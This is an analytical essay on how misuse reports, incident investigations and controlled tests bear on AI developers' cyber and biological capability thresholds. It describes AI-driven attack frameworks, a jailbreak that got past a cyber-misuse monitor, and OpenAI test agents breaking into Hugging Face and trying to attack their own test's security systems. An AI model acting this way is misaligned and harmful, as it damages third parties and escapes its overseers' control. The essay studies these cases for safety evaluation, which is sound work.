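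Developers release new models while misuse cases await publication. Between December 2025 and its September report, Anthropic introduced Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. By the time of that report, the model in a case from December was at least one generation old, and often several.

The delay weakens reassuring evidence more than evidence of danger. If a case shows that an older model could do something dangerous, its more capable successor probably can too, but reassuring evidence about the older model does not carry over. The delay is mainly a problem for outsiders, who may not learn of a case until the company has released its next model. The developer can use the case in its own threshold decisions as soon as its investigators understand it.

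## Evidence gathered outside the developers' own records

Victims, security firms and police also learn of AI-assisted attacks without relying on AI companies to report them. They can often establish whether an attack worked, which a developer usually can't, but they seldom learn which model the attacker used.

### How Google combines its sources

Google's reports use both kinds of evidence, combining Gemini data with Mandiant's investigations. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026) also lists Google's tracking of threat actors and the defences on its platforms as sources for the November report.

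| Source | What it usually shows | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini accounts | What the user asked and what the model answered | Whether the attack worked; any use of other companies' models |
| Investigation at a victim | How the attacker got in and what they took | Which model helped, if any; attacks that failed |
| An attacker's own server | Tools, instructions, stolen data and connections to models | Who ran it; which model did which task |

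The sources are most useful when one leads to another. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* (2025) describes an Iranian group that asked Gemini for help with a script for running remote commands. The script contained the group's encryption keys and the addresses of its control servers, which allowed Google to disrupt much more of the campaign than one account.

Combining sources also makes the reports easier to misread, because some findings have nothing to do with Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report describes a Chinese-linked group, UNC2814, that told Gemini to act as a security expert while it looked for flaws in TP-Link devices. Unlike this example, the report's most famous case is not evidence about Gemini.

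### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

Google examined exploits from several criminal groups that were planning to break into many organisations at once, and found one for a previously unknown flaw in a popular tool for administering computers over the web. The exploit, a Python script, bypassed two-factor authentication, but an attacker still needed a valid username and password.

Google Threat Intelligence Group did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, but had high confidence that some AI model had helped them find and exploit the flaw. The script was full of tutorial-style comments and had detailed help menus, textbook formatting, and a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

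These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script, since few criminals would bother to invent an official-looking score for their own exploit. They are much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because the script would have looked much the same if the criminals had found the flaw themselves and asked a model only to write the code.

Google's argument that AI discovered the flaw rests on the type of flaw. The tool's programmer had written an exception that contradicted the two-factor rule. Standard scanning software tends to miss this kind of mistake because it looks for crashes and unsafe handling of data. Language models are good at noticing when code contradicts its programmer's intention, but so are human code reviewers. The type of flaw therefore makes AI discovery more likely but falls far short of proving it.

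Google did not name the model. If Google shared the script, the developer of any hosted model could search its records for it. But if the criminals ran the model on their own computers, its developer would have no records of that use to search.

SiliconANGLE (2026) called the exploit the "first confirmed case of its kind", a stronger claim than Google's "we believe". It also reported that errors in the criminals' implementation had probably hindered the exploit's use. One faulty exploit that needs a password falls far short of OpenAI's Critical cyber level, which requires zero-days in many hardened critical systems. It could be relevant to the High level, which covers automated discovery and exploitation, but only if the model worked without much direction. Google had no record of the conversation to show whether the model did.

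### exploit_agent

The November report describes a discovery that is more informative about automation. Google found that an operator had left a staging server, a machine where attackers keep tools and stolen data, exposed to the internet. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the server hosted an agent framework called exploit_agent, which was connected to several leading commercial models and to others that ran locally.

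The framework automatically compared old and new versions of popular web applications, drafted an exploit and ran it, so that the operator could attack sites before they installed security updates. The server also held data from victims and scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, hidden programs that let an attacker control a web server. Another script removed webshells that rival attackers had left. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

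The stolen data shows that the operator had real victims, but the operator could have obtained it with the password-guessing scripts instead of exploit_agent. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not explicitly link exploit_agent to the stolen data, give the number of victims or name the operator. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, went further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, describing the automated exploitation as a way "to gain unauthorised access to organisations".

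The operator's use of several models is a bigger problem for anyone interested in capability thresholds. One model may have found the flaws while another wrote the exploits, or the operator may have been comparing them. The configuration file might help, because a comment in it described the API keys as being for an "exploit_agent pilot". If Google recovered working keys, each company that had issued one could look up the requests made with it, but this would not cover the local models.

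### A "threshold" and a "first"

The "threshold" in the November report's title refers to a threshold in attackers' activity, not a critical capability level in Google DeepMind's safety framework, so the framework requires no safeguards when attackers cross it.

The report also claims a "first", which news outlets described in different ways.

| Source | What was new | Stages without a person |
|---|---|---|
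| Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* | An attack run "end-to-end" by AI | All of them |
| TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) | An autonomous cyberattack | All of them, by the headline |
| Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* | A system "designed to" find flaws and develop exploits, which could then run them | Discovery and exploitation |
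| Google's own wording, as NDTV quotes it | The first such case that Google had identified | Discovery and exploitation |

Google's quoted claim covers only part of the kill chain, the successive stages of a cyberattack. After exploitation, an intruder still has to explore the network, find something valuable and take it. The server had scripts for some of this work, but the claim does not include a model running them unattended. A person also built or installed the framework and presumably chose its targets.

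Computer worms have exploited machines without human direction for decades, but they carry exploits that somebody wrote in advance. What is new in exploit_agent is that models worked out the flaws and wrote the exploits, which is the part relevant to OpenAI's High level. The flaws already had patches, so the case provides little evidence about models' ability to find zero-days.

Google reported in September that it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines on real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Ten weeks later, it had observed this. The practice may be older than Google's discovery of it. Google found exploit_agent because somebody left a server open, and a more careful operator could have been doing the same thing for months.

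### Which model did the work

Attackers can now download frameworks like this. The best known is ARTEX, an open-source tool released in July 2026 that tests a network's defences by attacking it. The FBI issued an alert about it on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) explains that ARTEX has no model of its own. Users connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi, so knowing that an attacker used ARTEX does not show which model they used.

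The FBI had better evidence, from an analysis of ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which was cheap and had no observable guardrails when users described an attack as a security test. This evidence helps show which models attackers prefer, but it doesn't identify the model used in a particular break-in. Some attackers also mix tools. In the attacks on three South Korean banks, a Chinese-speaking attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

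The brand name of an attacker's tool can also mislead readers about which developer's model was used. NDTV describes a campaign, reported by the security firm GreyNoise, against the print-management software PaperCut. The attacker ran hundreds of AI agents in OpenAI's Codex framework, but with a DeepSeek model. GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries. The attacker went from an empty workspace to running commands on a first victim's system in just under four hours, and later compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

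The PaperCut campaign looks like the removal of a bottleneck to scaling attacks, which is how OpenAI defines its High level. But if DeepSeek's model did the work, the campaign is direct evidence only about that model in that framework. It is also indirect evidence about stronger models, which could probably do at least as much in the same framework if their safeguards were removed.

Outside evidence occasionally identifies the model. The Android malware PROMPTSPY, which the security firm ESET discovered, sends a description of the victim's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which replies with where to tap. Google Threat Intelligence Group could read the model's name and the fixed part of the prompt in the malware's code. This is about as clear as such evidence gets, but choosing where to tap on a phone is far below a cyber capability threshold.

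### Attempts and successes in the FBI's cases

The FBI wrote in an alert that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations, and that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. If the first claim is right, ARTEX gives novices uplift, but press accounts of the alert do not include a test of that claim, such as a comparison with similar people working without ARTEX.

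Outside accounts also disagree about the results of attacks. In one attack, intruders used a compromise of the ConnectWise backup service to reach its customers. Infosecurity Magazine reported that this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments. Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying "attempted authentication", which means only that the attackers tried to log in. According to iAfrica, the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 environments that the attackers had compromised. That is about 7% of 2,250.

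Reports on Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, show a similar gap. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) cites the security firm CrowdStrike as finding that the group had breached about 140 targets. iAfrica, also citing CrowdStrike, reports at least nine compromised organisations out of more than 200 targeted. Someone may have counted targets as victims, an easy mistake that could seriously distort estimates of what a model can do.

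The Vanguard USA also reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents in October and early November. Decoys are useful because they record even attacks that would have failed against a real victim. One campaign stole access keys for AI models and used them to pay for further thefts.

### Counts of exploited flaws

If AI were giving attackers a lot of help, the total number of attacks might rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) is one place to look for this. The table combines figures from it, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

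| Monthly average | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All exploited flaws | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws already known (the difference) | 2.5 | 7 |

Several news reports compared the 22 zero-days in August 2026 with the 2025 monthly average of 8. The comparison is accurate but uses the most extreme month. Zero-days averaged 11 a month from January to August 2026, or about 88 in total. Without August, that leaves about 66 over seven months, or 9.4 a month, which is hardly any increase over 2025.

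ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes Google's warning that software makers' disclosure cycles and bursts of attacker activity can easily sway monthly counts. Google also revises its zero-day figures as investigators discover older attacks. August may still be the start of a trend.

The growth in attacks on known flaws is proportionally much larger. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google thought it "possible" that attackers were using AI to turn patches and published details into exploits more quickly. The pattern fits exploit_agent, but it also fits an explanation in which defenders use AI to find more flaws and attackers exploit the published details by ordinary means. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. A defensive AI agent found one of the flaws, in remote-access software from BeyondTrust, and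 Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting it within four days of disclosure.

The zero-day counts do not show whether an attacker used AI. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) reports that Google identified who first used 42 of the zero-days it tracked in 2025. The largest group was commercial spyware companies, with 15, and those companies were finding zero-days long before language models could help. A flat count would not rule out a dangerous model either, since an attacker with a good zero-day tries to hide it.

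### The October surge

Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms in late November 2026, and most reported sharp increases in October. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) contains the full results, some of which are in the table.

| Firm | What it counted | Change in October |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls for help from regular customers | Five times as many |
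| Sygnia | Attacks | Three times October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than twice its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on October 2025; severe incidents level |
| Sophos | Incidents | Flat on October 2025; billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | Flat on October 2025 |

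Attacks probably did rise, since so many firms reported an increase. It is harder to say by how much, because the firms counted different things. Calls for help are an especially unreliable measure in a busy month. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June, and those victims presumably called other firms, so one break-in could add to several firms' totals.

The firms mostly blamed AI, but their figures include incidents of every kind. Serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, also emerged in October, and researchers had found them using AI. Defenders' use of AI may therefore have caused some of the surge.

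Rapid7's figures are the most relevant to capability thresholds. They show a rise in incidents but not in severe ones, as one would expect if AI were helping attackers carry out more simple attacks. That could still matter for a threshold about scale, but it is not a sign that attacks are approaching severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Even the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month, whatever part AI played in it, was at most 3% of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition.

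Verizon's annual breach report is of limited use as outside evidence. ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI* cites Verizon for a 34% rise in the exploitation of flaws "last year", but does not identify the edition, so the figure may predate most of these attacks. Verizon's 2026 edition also includes results from Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, and where it uses those results, its agreement with Anthropic is not independent confirmation.

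### Estimating what both sources miss

Developers and incident responders each see part of the misuse, and the overlap between their lists of cases can give an estimate of the total. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers know of 40 AI-assisted campaigns, responders know of 30, and 6 are on both lists. Responders have found 6 of the developers' 40 campaigns, or 15%. If they find 15% of all campaigns, their 30 must be 15% of the total:

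$$N \approx \frac{40 \times 30}{6} = 200$$

Together the two lists contain $40 + 30 - 6 = 64$ campaigns, so about 136 would be unknown to both. Even if everything else is right, this estimate is rough, because with an overlap of only 6, chance alone leaves a plausible range of roughly 100 to 500 for the total.

The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't change a campaign's chance of being on the other. This assumption is unlikely to hold here. The table shows how the estimate changes with the overlap if the true total is 200.

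| Campaigns on both lists | Estimate | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | Developers ban attackers before they reach a victim, so responders never hear of them |
| 6 | 200 | The lists are independent |
| 12 | 100 | Both sources catch the same careless attackers, or one tips off the other |

Google could try this with Gemini accounts and Mandiant's cases, but the two lists would be far from independent, because Google has often searched Gemini for groups it already tracked. The lists would also be hard to match, because companies give the same attackers different names. Each missed match inflates the estimate.

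Campaigns on private models cause a different problem because developers cannot see them at all. Suppose there are 100 of these in addition to the 200. If responders find 15% of them too, their list grows to 45 and the estimate is $40 \times 45 / 6 = 300$, the correct total. Developers' inability to see private campaigns therefore does not distort the estimate as long as responders find those campaigns as easily as the others.

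Responders probably find a smaller share of the campaigns that use private models. They have to recognise that a campaign used AI, and a private model leaves no account or key to a commercial service for them to trace. ITPro describes a Chinese-linked group, UNC6508, that ran a local model during a campaign against US medical facilities. Investigators could find the model because the group had put it on hijacked cloud systems. They might never have known about it if the group had used its own computers. If responders find only 5% of the private campaigns, the estimate falls to 233. If they find none, the estimate is 200 however many private campaigns there are.

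Even a flawed estimate of developers' chance of detecting a campaign would help readers interpret a silent report. In the example, developers know of 6 of the responders' 30 campaigns, so that chance is about 20%. The earlier worked example assumed 50%, and a silent report lowered the probability of a crossed threshold from 0.30 to 0.26. At 20%, the probability falls only to 0.29.

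## Controlled tests and the evidence behind actual threshold decisions

Developers can't wait for a good estimate of unseen misuse before deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. They have relied mainly on tests they run before release and describe in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI has made three major threshold decisions since mid-2025 and cited no misuse case as a reason for any of them.

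### The decisions and their dates

The table sets the main decisions beside misuse reports from about the same time.

| Date | Threshold decision | Misuse reports |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry | OpenAI's ten cases (June); Anthropic's data-extortion case GTG-2002 (August) |
| November 2025 | OpenAI rates GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity | Anthropic's espionage case GTG-1002 |
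| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | Google's finding of no "breakthrough capabilities" |
| July 2026 | Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities | Google's report of an exploit probably built with AI (May) |
| September 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity; Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 | Anthropic's long report, with cyber, biological and weapons cases |

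Timing explains much of the gap between the two columns. A model has no record of customer misuse on the day it comes out, so any case published by then involves an older model or another company's. The poxvirus grant application, for example, dates from the end of August, about a month after Anthropic rated Opus 5.

OpenAI could still have cited older cases, because its framework calls for a judgment on all the available evidence.

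### Two precautionary ratings

ChatGPT agent could browse the web and run code as well as answer questions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI still rated the model High because earlier models had been close to the threshold, and several small improvements together might have put this one over it.

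The individual results were mixed. The model did no better than its predecessors on a virology test. It set a new high on a test of fixing laboratory protocols, but scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave it ten questions that required thorough searches of the scientific literature. The model answered four correctly, whereas OpenAI's earlier o3 model had averaged 1.5.

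Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could delay even a semi-experienced person by months. This is fairly weak support for a threshold about novices, so the rating rested more on the trend than on any single result.

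*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, similarly concluded that the model performed much like o3. It noted that OpenAI was for the first time relying on safeguards, and not only on a lack of dangerous abilities, to argue that a model was safe. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), praised the decision to assign the High rating without definitive evidence.

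OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, but this time past attacks helped it choose what to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company studied earlier cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It then used one test for each skill. The incidents were not evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do, and OpenAI doesn't name them or say whether the attackers used AI.

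GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. It matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional hacking puzzles and scored slightly higher on exploiting flaws in web applications (90% against 87%). The largest gain was in simulated attacks on whole networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor completed 8. A model needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass a scenario, and OpenAI warned that the networks lacked the defences of a hardened target.

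Tests by Irregular, an outside security lab, were less clear. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at its network attack challenges, but the older GPT-5.2-thinking, which OpenAI had not rated High, succeeded in all of them. Irregular ran the two models with different agent software, so the comparison is loose. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in Irregular's suite of longer, multi-stage attacks. OpenAI considered good scores on its own three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and gave the rating because it could not rule the ability out.

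A misuse case could meet that standard more easily than it could prove that a model had crossed a threshold. In the earlier worked example, the probability of a crossing was 0.46 after a dramatic report from a developer that often overstated its cases, and 0.26 when the developer stayed silent. Neither probability is low enough to rule out a crossing, though 0.46 is poor proof of one. Under a precautionary rule, misuse reports could therefore justify stronger safeguards but would rarely justify weaker ones.

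### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, it believed the model had reached that level.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most persuasive tests. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and the goal of breaking in. They could supervise the work for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find flaws in a hardened operating system and build an exploit that gave an ordinary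 user greater control of the machine.

In these tests, OpenAI recorded Astra finding flaws and exploiting them without expert guidance, which is the evidence that was missing for the criminals' zero-day exploit that Google described in May.

The benchmark scores call for more caution. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into exploits, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 flaws disclosed after the training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

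Whether this evidence meets the Critical threshold depends on how one reads the definition. One route to Critical requires zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's expert tests covered one browser and one operating system. In Irregular's broader tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's conclusion is defensible if a target can be "hardened" without being "fully hardened", a question of wording that more tests of the same kind would not settle.

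### Anthropic's biological ratings

Anthropic placed Opus 5 between its two weapons thresholds, treating it as able to help with non-novel weapons but not novel ones. Anthropic later deployed Sonnet 5.5 with the same biological and chemical protections as Opus 5.

To place a model below the upper threshold, Anthropic has to show that the model lacks an ability. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's public evidence, found that most of the case rested on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Mythos 5.1 failed to give the testers strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance.

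When testers fail to get weapons help from a model, the result resembles a misuse report that lists no weapons cases. It is better evidence, because Anthropic can choose skilled testers, tell them what to attempt and record every failure. The result still depends on how hard the testers tried, and a well-funded weapons programme might spend far longer and get more from the model.

### Measuring uplift directly

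Most of these tests measure what a model can do. To measure uplift, a developer has to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited Anthropic with one such trial and found none at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI has since listed earlier laboratory uplift studies among the evidence it considered for Astra.

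In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The difference between the groups' average scores estimates the uplift, $Y_1 - Y_0$.

Groups this small can easily miss an effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10 people in each group and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on a scale of 100. The standard error of the difference is

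$$20 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{10}} \approx 8.9 \text{ points}$$

The margin of error would be about 19 points either way, so the trial could not reliably detect a real gain of 15 points. With 100 people in each group, the margin would be less than 6 points. Even a large trial of this design would measure only how well people plan, and someone with an excellent plan might still fail to obtain or grow a pathogen.

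Refusals are another problem that a test can handle better than a misuse report. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes, the score rose to 90%. Astra's true ability lies between the two scores. An investigator who finds a refusal in a banned user's records has no similar way to bound what the model could have done.

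The table compares the two kinds of evidence more generally.

| | Controlled tests | Misuse reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer can test it before release and remove its safeguards | Usually the released product, with safeguards |
| Task | The same for each model, but often simplified | Whatever the attacker wants to achieve |
| People | Staff, outside experts or paid participants | Real actors with their own money, skills and motives |
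| Targets | Simulations or copies of real software | Organisations with real defences and real neglect |
| Failures | The tester can count them | The developer misses many and publishes few |
| Comparison without the model | Possible with a control group | The developer has to infer it |

### Leading and lagging indicators

Misuse reports are a lagging indicator, but capability tests can be a leading one because a developer can run them before criminals have access to the model. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* rated the model below High in cybersecurity but predicted that models would cross the threshold soon. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High less than three months later.

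If attackers took two months to adopt a new model, and its developer took two more to notice them and another five to publish the case, the report would appear nine months after the model's release. OpenAI went from its first High rating in cybersecurity to its first Critical rating in about seven months. On that schedule, a report about the first High model would come out after the first Critical rating.

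Tests aren't always the main evidence for a threshold decision, though. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on ability, because better agent software or longer runs might reveal more. Tests also become less informative as models improve. By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped using the hacking puzzles and the web-application test behind February's High rating, because models had become too good at them.

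A blocked request, like the one that began the chikungunya investigation, can also be an early sign of demand, even though the eventual report is a lagging indicator of harm. A developer could use a run of blocked requests to decide which ability to test next.

### When tests and cases disagree

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity, and a week later Google reported that attackers had gained no breakthrough capabilities. Both could be right, because OpenAI was judging what a new model might be able to do, while Google was mostly describing what attackers had done in the last quarter of 2025, before that model existed. OpenAI's High level also doesn't require a breakthrough.

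In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude had found and exploited flaws on live networks, while OpenAI rated its own latest coding model below High. The findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different models. But OpenAI's approach might well have placed the Claude model used in GTG-1002 below High too. OpenAI wanted consistent performance, and kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked this consistency. Claude's results in GTG-1002 were also unreliable.

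The attackers got around this weakness by checking Claude's work themselves, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. A test of a model working alone can therefore understate what the model and a competent person can do together. This is not a problem for the parts of the Critical threshold that require a model to work without human intervention. It matters more for the High threshold, which concerns removing bottlenecks, because a group may be able to attack many more targets even if people still have to check the results.

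In biology, tests have suggested more risk than the published misuse cases show. OpenAI has treated models as High since July 2025, yet none of the five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved a novice. Safeguards may have stopped novices, or few may have tried. The tests may also overstate how much a model helps someone who has to do the physical work. OpenAI allows for this last explanation, since it treats Astra as High "precautionarily" and writes that further laboratory uplift studies might change its conclusion.

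### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, and that later testing suggested the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the breach.

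The breach combined conditions that usually occur separately. OpenAI was running the agents itself, as in a laboratory test, without the safeguards it used in its public products. But the victim was a real company that had not agreed to take part. No malicious user was involved, so nobody had to guess how skilled such a user was.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is hard to apply to the breach because there was no attacker whose uplift could be estimated. The breach could count towards OpenAI's cyber levels, which don't depend on uplift. It is direct evidence that the agents could compromise a real organisation, although one breach is far from the severe harm that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent.

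A misuse report would not have captured this ability, because it covers malicious customers, and neither would an ordinary test score. Under the ExploitGym rules in Astra's system card, a model gets credit only if it exploits the intended flaw, so a break-in somewhere else would get no credit.

OpenAI kept the breach separate from its decision about Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the breach and Astra's early test results as separate reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring.

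It also built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The test measures whether a model attempts such an attack, not whether it could succeed. OpenAI later cautioned that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

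Anthropic, whose models had also broken into real systems during tests, did change an official rating in response to incidents. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Real incidents can therefore affect a developer's formal judgement, but this rating concerns what models might do of their own accord and is not a capability threshold.

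### What misuse findings change

Misuse findings have had a clearer effect on safeguards. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts found that dangerous users could look ordinary if investigators counted only their techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but stood out because its software linked those techniques into an automated attack. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is now developing ways to detect this kind of automation, such as a model selecting where to go next inside a network without human direction.

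On its most capable models, Anthropic has also started blocking some requests in real time, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. It sends riskier requests that could serve either attack or defence through a verification programme, so that security professionals can keep using Claude for them. These changes affect who can use a model's abilities, whether or not the model has crossed a threshold.

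Misuse findings can also change the tests. Anthropic's new evaluations of conventional weapons work address a kind of misuse for which no developer has a dedicated threshold. If models improve quickly on these evaluations, Anthropic could base a threshold on the ability they measure. OpenAI also uses real conversations, but mostly to test safeguards. Its cybersecurity safety tests, which include exchanges that its classifiers flagged, measure whether a model follows policy, not how well it could carry out an attack.

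Threshold decisions also change what later misuse reports can contain. When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it added a monitor that checks prompts and answers about cybersecurity and can trigger an investigation of the account. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 89% of the model's risky answers, but only 24% of the answers it flagged were risky, or about three false alarms for every correct flag. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms can delay the detection of malicious users.

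Testers also looked for ways past the monitor. The UK government's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that worked with a single message. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests. OpenAI noticed that the more skilled groups in its red-teaming campaigns found general-purpose jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent more time and reported none. If attackers differ in the same way, the cases the monitor adds to future misuse reports will mostly involve less skilled attackers.
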